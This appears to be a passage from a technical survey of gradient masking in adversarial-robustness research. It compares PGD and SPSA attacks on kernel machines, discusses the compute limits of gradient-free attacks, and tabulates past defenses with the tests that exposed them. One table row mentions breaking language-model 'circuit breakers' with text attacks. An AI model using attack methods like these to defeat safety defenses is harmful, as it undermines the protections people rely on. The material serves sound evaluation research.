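A kernel machine classifies an input by its similarity to the training examples. In *Adversarial Robustness of Kernel Machines*, Yadav, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) found that these models often resist attack better than neural networks. One kept 73.4% accuracy on images of handwritten Japanese characters at a bound of 40/255, compared with 28.0% for an adversarially trained network. To check for masking, the researchers compared PGD and a self-adjusting version of it with SPSA.

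SPSA did better than the gradient-based attacks on only one family of models, Laplacian random feature classifiers. These approximate a kernel machine by adding up many waves with random frequencies, and the Laplacian kernel draws those frequencies from a distribution that often produces very high ones. Yadav and colleagues blame these high frequencies for the uninformative gradients. A wave with a height of 0.01 and a frequency of 10,000 can have a slope of 100 but never changes the output by more than 0.02, so it can dominate the gradient without helping the attacker much. In an SPSA estimate with δ = 0.01, the same wave contributes a slope of at most 1.

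The test clearly exposed that family, but it is weaker evidence for the others. SPSA also does worse than PGD on the network with clipped gradients, even though that network has no robustness. All the attacks also used the cross-entropy loss. If that loss saturated, SPSA would measure no difference between its two points and would fail for the same reason as PGD. A margin loss, which Uesato and colleagues used, would remove this second doubt.

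### When the test itself fails

Gradient-free attacks need a great deal of computing. Uesato and colleagues ran SPSA on an undefended ImageNet network, varying the number of patterns per step. The network's accuracy was 29% with 256 patterns, 2% with 2,048, and 0% with 8,192. Gomes used 256 patterns and at most 15 steps, about one two-hundredth of the computing that Uesato and colleagues allowed. This may be why the clipped-gradient network still had 41% accuracy under SPSA.

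A tester can run the gradient-free attack on an undefended network first. If it fails there, its failure against the defense is little evidence that the defense is robust. But a weak attack can still pass this check, as Gomes's weak version of SPSA did when it fooled the undefended ResNet-18 on every image.

Some defenses also disrupt gradient-free attacks. Randomized defenses do this, as the tests of diffusion purifiers showed. Others round the output probabilities, which hides the small differences that SPSA measures. An attack that uses only labels avoids the rounding problem but needs many more queries, often over 100,000 per image.

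The people who run these tests usually also designed the defense. They choose the number of attack steps, the stand-in model for a transfer attack and the number of random patterns, and a weak choice nearly always makes the defense look better. A report that a defense passed a test is therefore of little use unless it includes these settings.

The table lists a test that exposed, or could have exposed, the problem in each of the main earlier cases. In half of these cases, the original results already contained the evidence, although the researchers did not always recognize it.

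| Case | Revealing test or result | Where it appeared |
|---|---|---|
| Defensive distillation | Gradients close to zero | Original results |
| Saturated networks | Gradients exactly zero | Later test |
| Label leaking | Higher accuracy under attack than without | Original results |
| Single-step adversarial training | Transfer attack beats the network's own gradient | Later test |
| Catastrophic overfitting | PGD succeeds where FGSM fails | Original results |
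| Dimensionality detector | Unbounded attack fails | Original results |
| Thermometer encoding | Transfer attack beats white-box attack | Original results |
| JPEG compression | SPSA beats transfer attack | Later test |
| Spiking networks | Other surrogates give stronger attacks | Later test |
| Random resizing and padding | Attack works on fixed patterns but not on new ones | Original results |
| Stochastic activation pruning | Transfer attack beats white-box attack | Original results |
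| PixelDefend | SPSA beats transfer attack | Later test |
| Defense-GAN | Unbounded attack fails | Original results |
| Diffusion purifiers | Finite differences with fixed randomness | Could have exposed it |
| Logit pairing | More steps and starting points | Later test |
| Some TRADES runs | Square Attack beats PGD | Later test |
| Sabre | Accuracy far above chance at a bound of 0.5 | Original results |
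| Ensemble Everything Everywhere | Transfer from a simpler version, and a unit test | Later test |
| Circuit breakers | Text attack beats embedding attack | Original results |
| NegLS | Check of the gradient's size | Could have exposed it |
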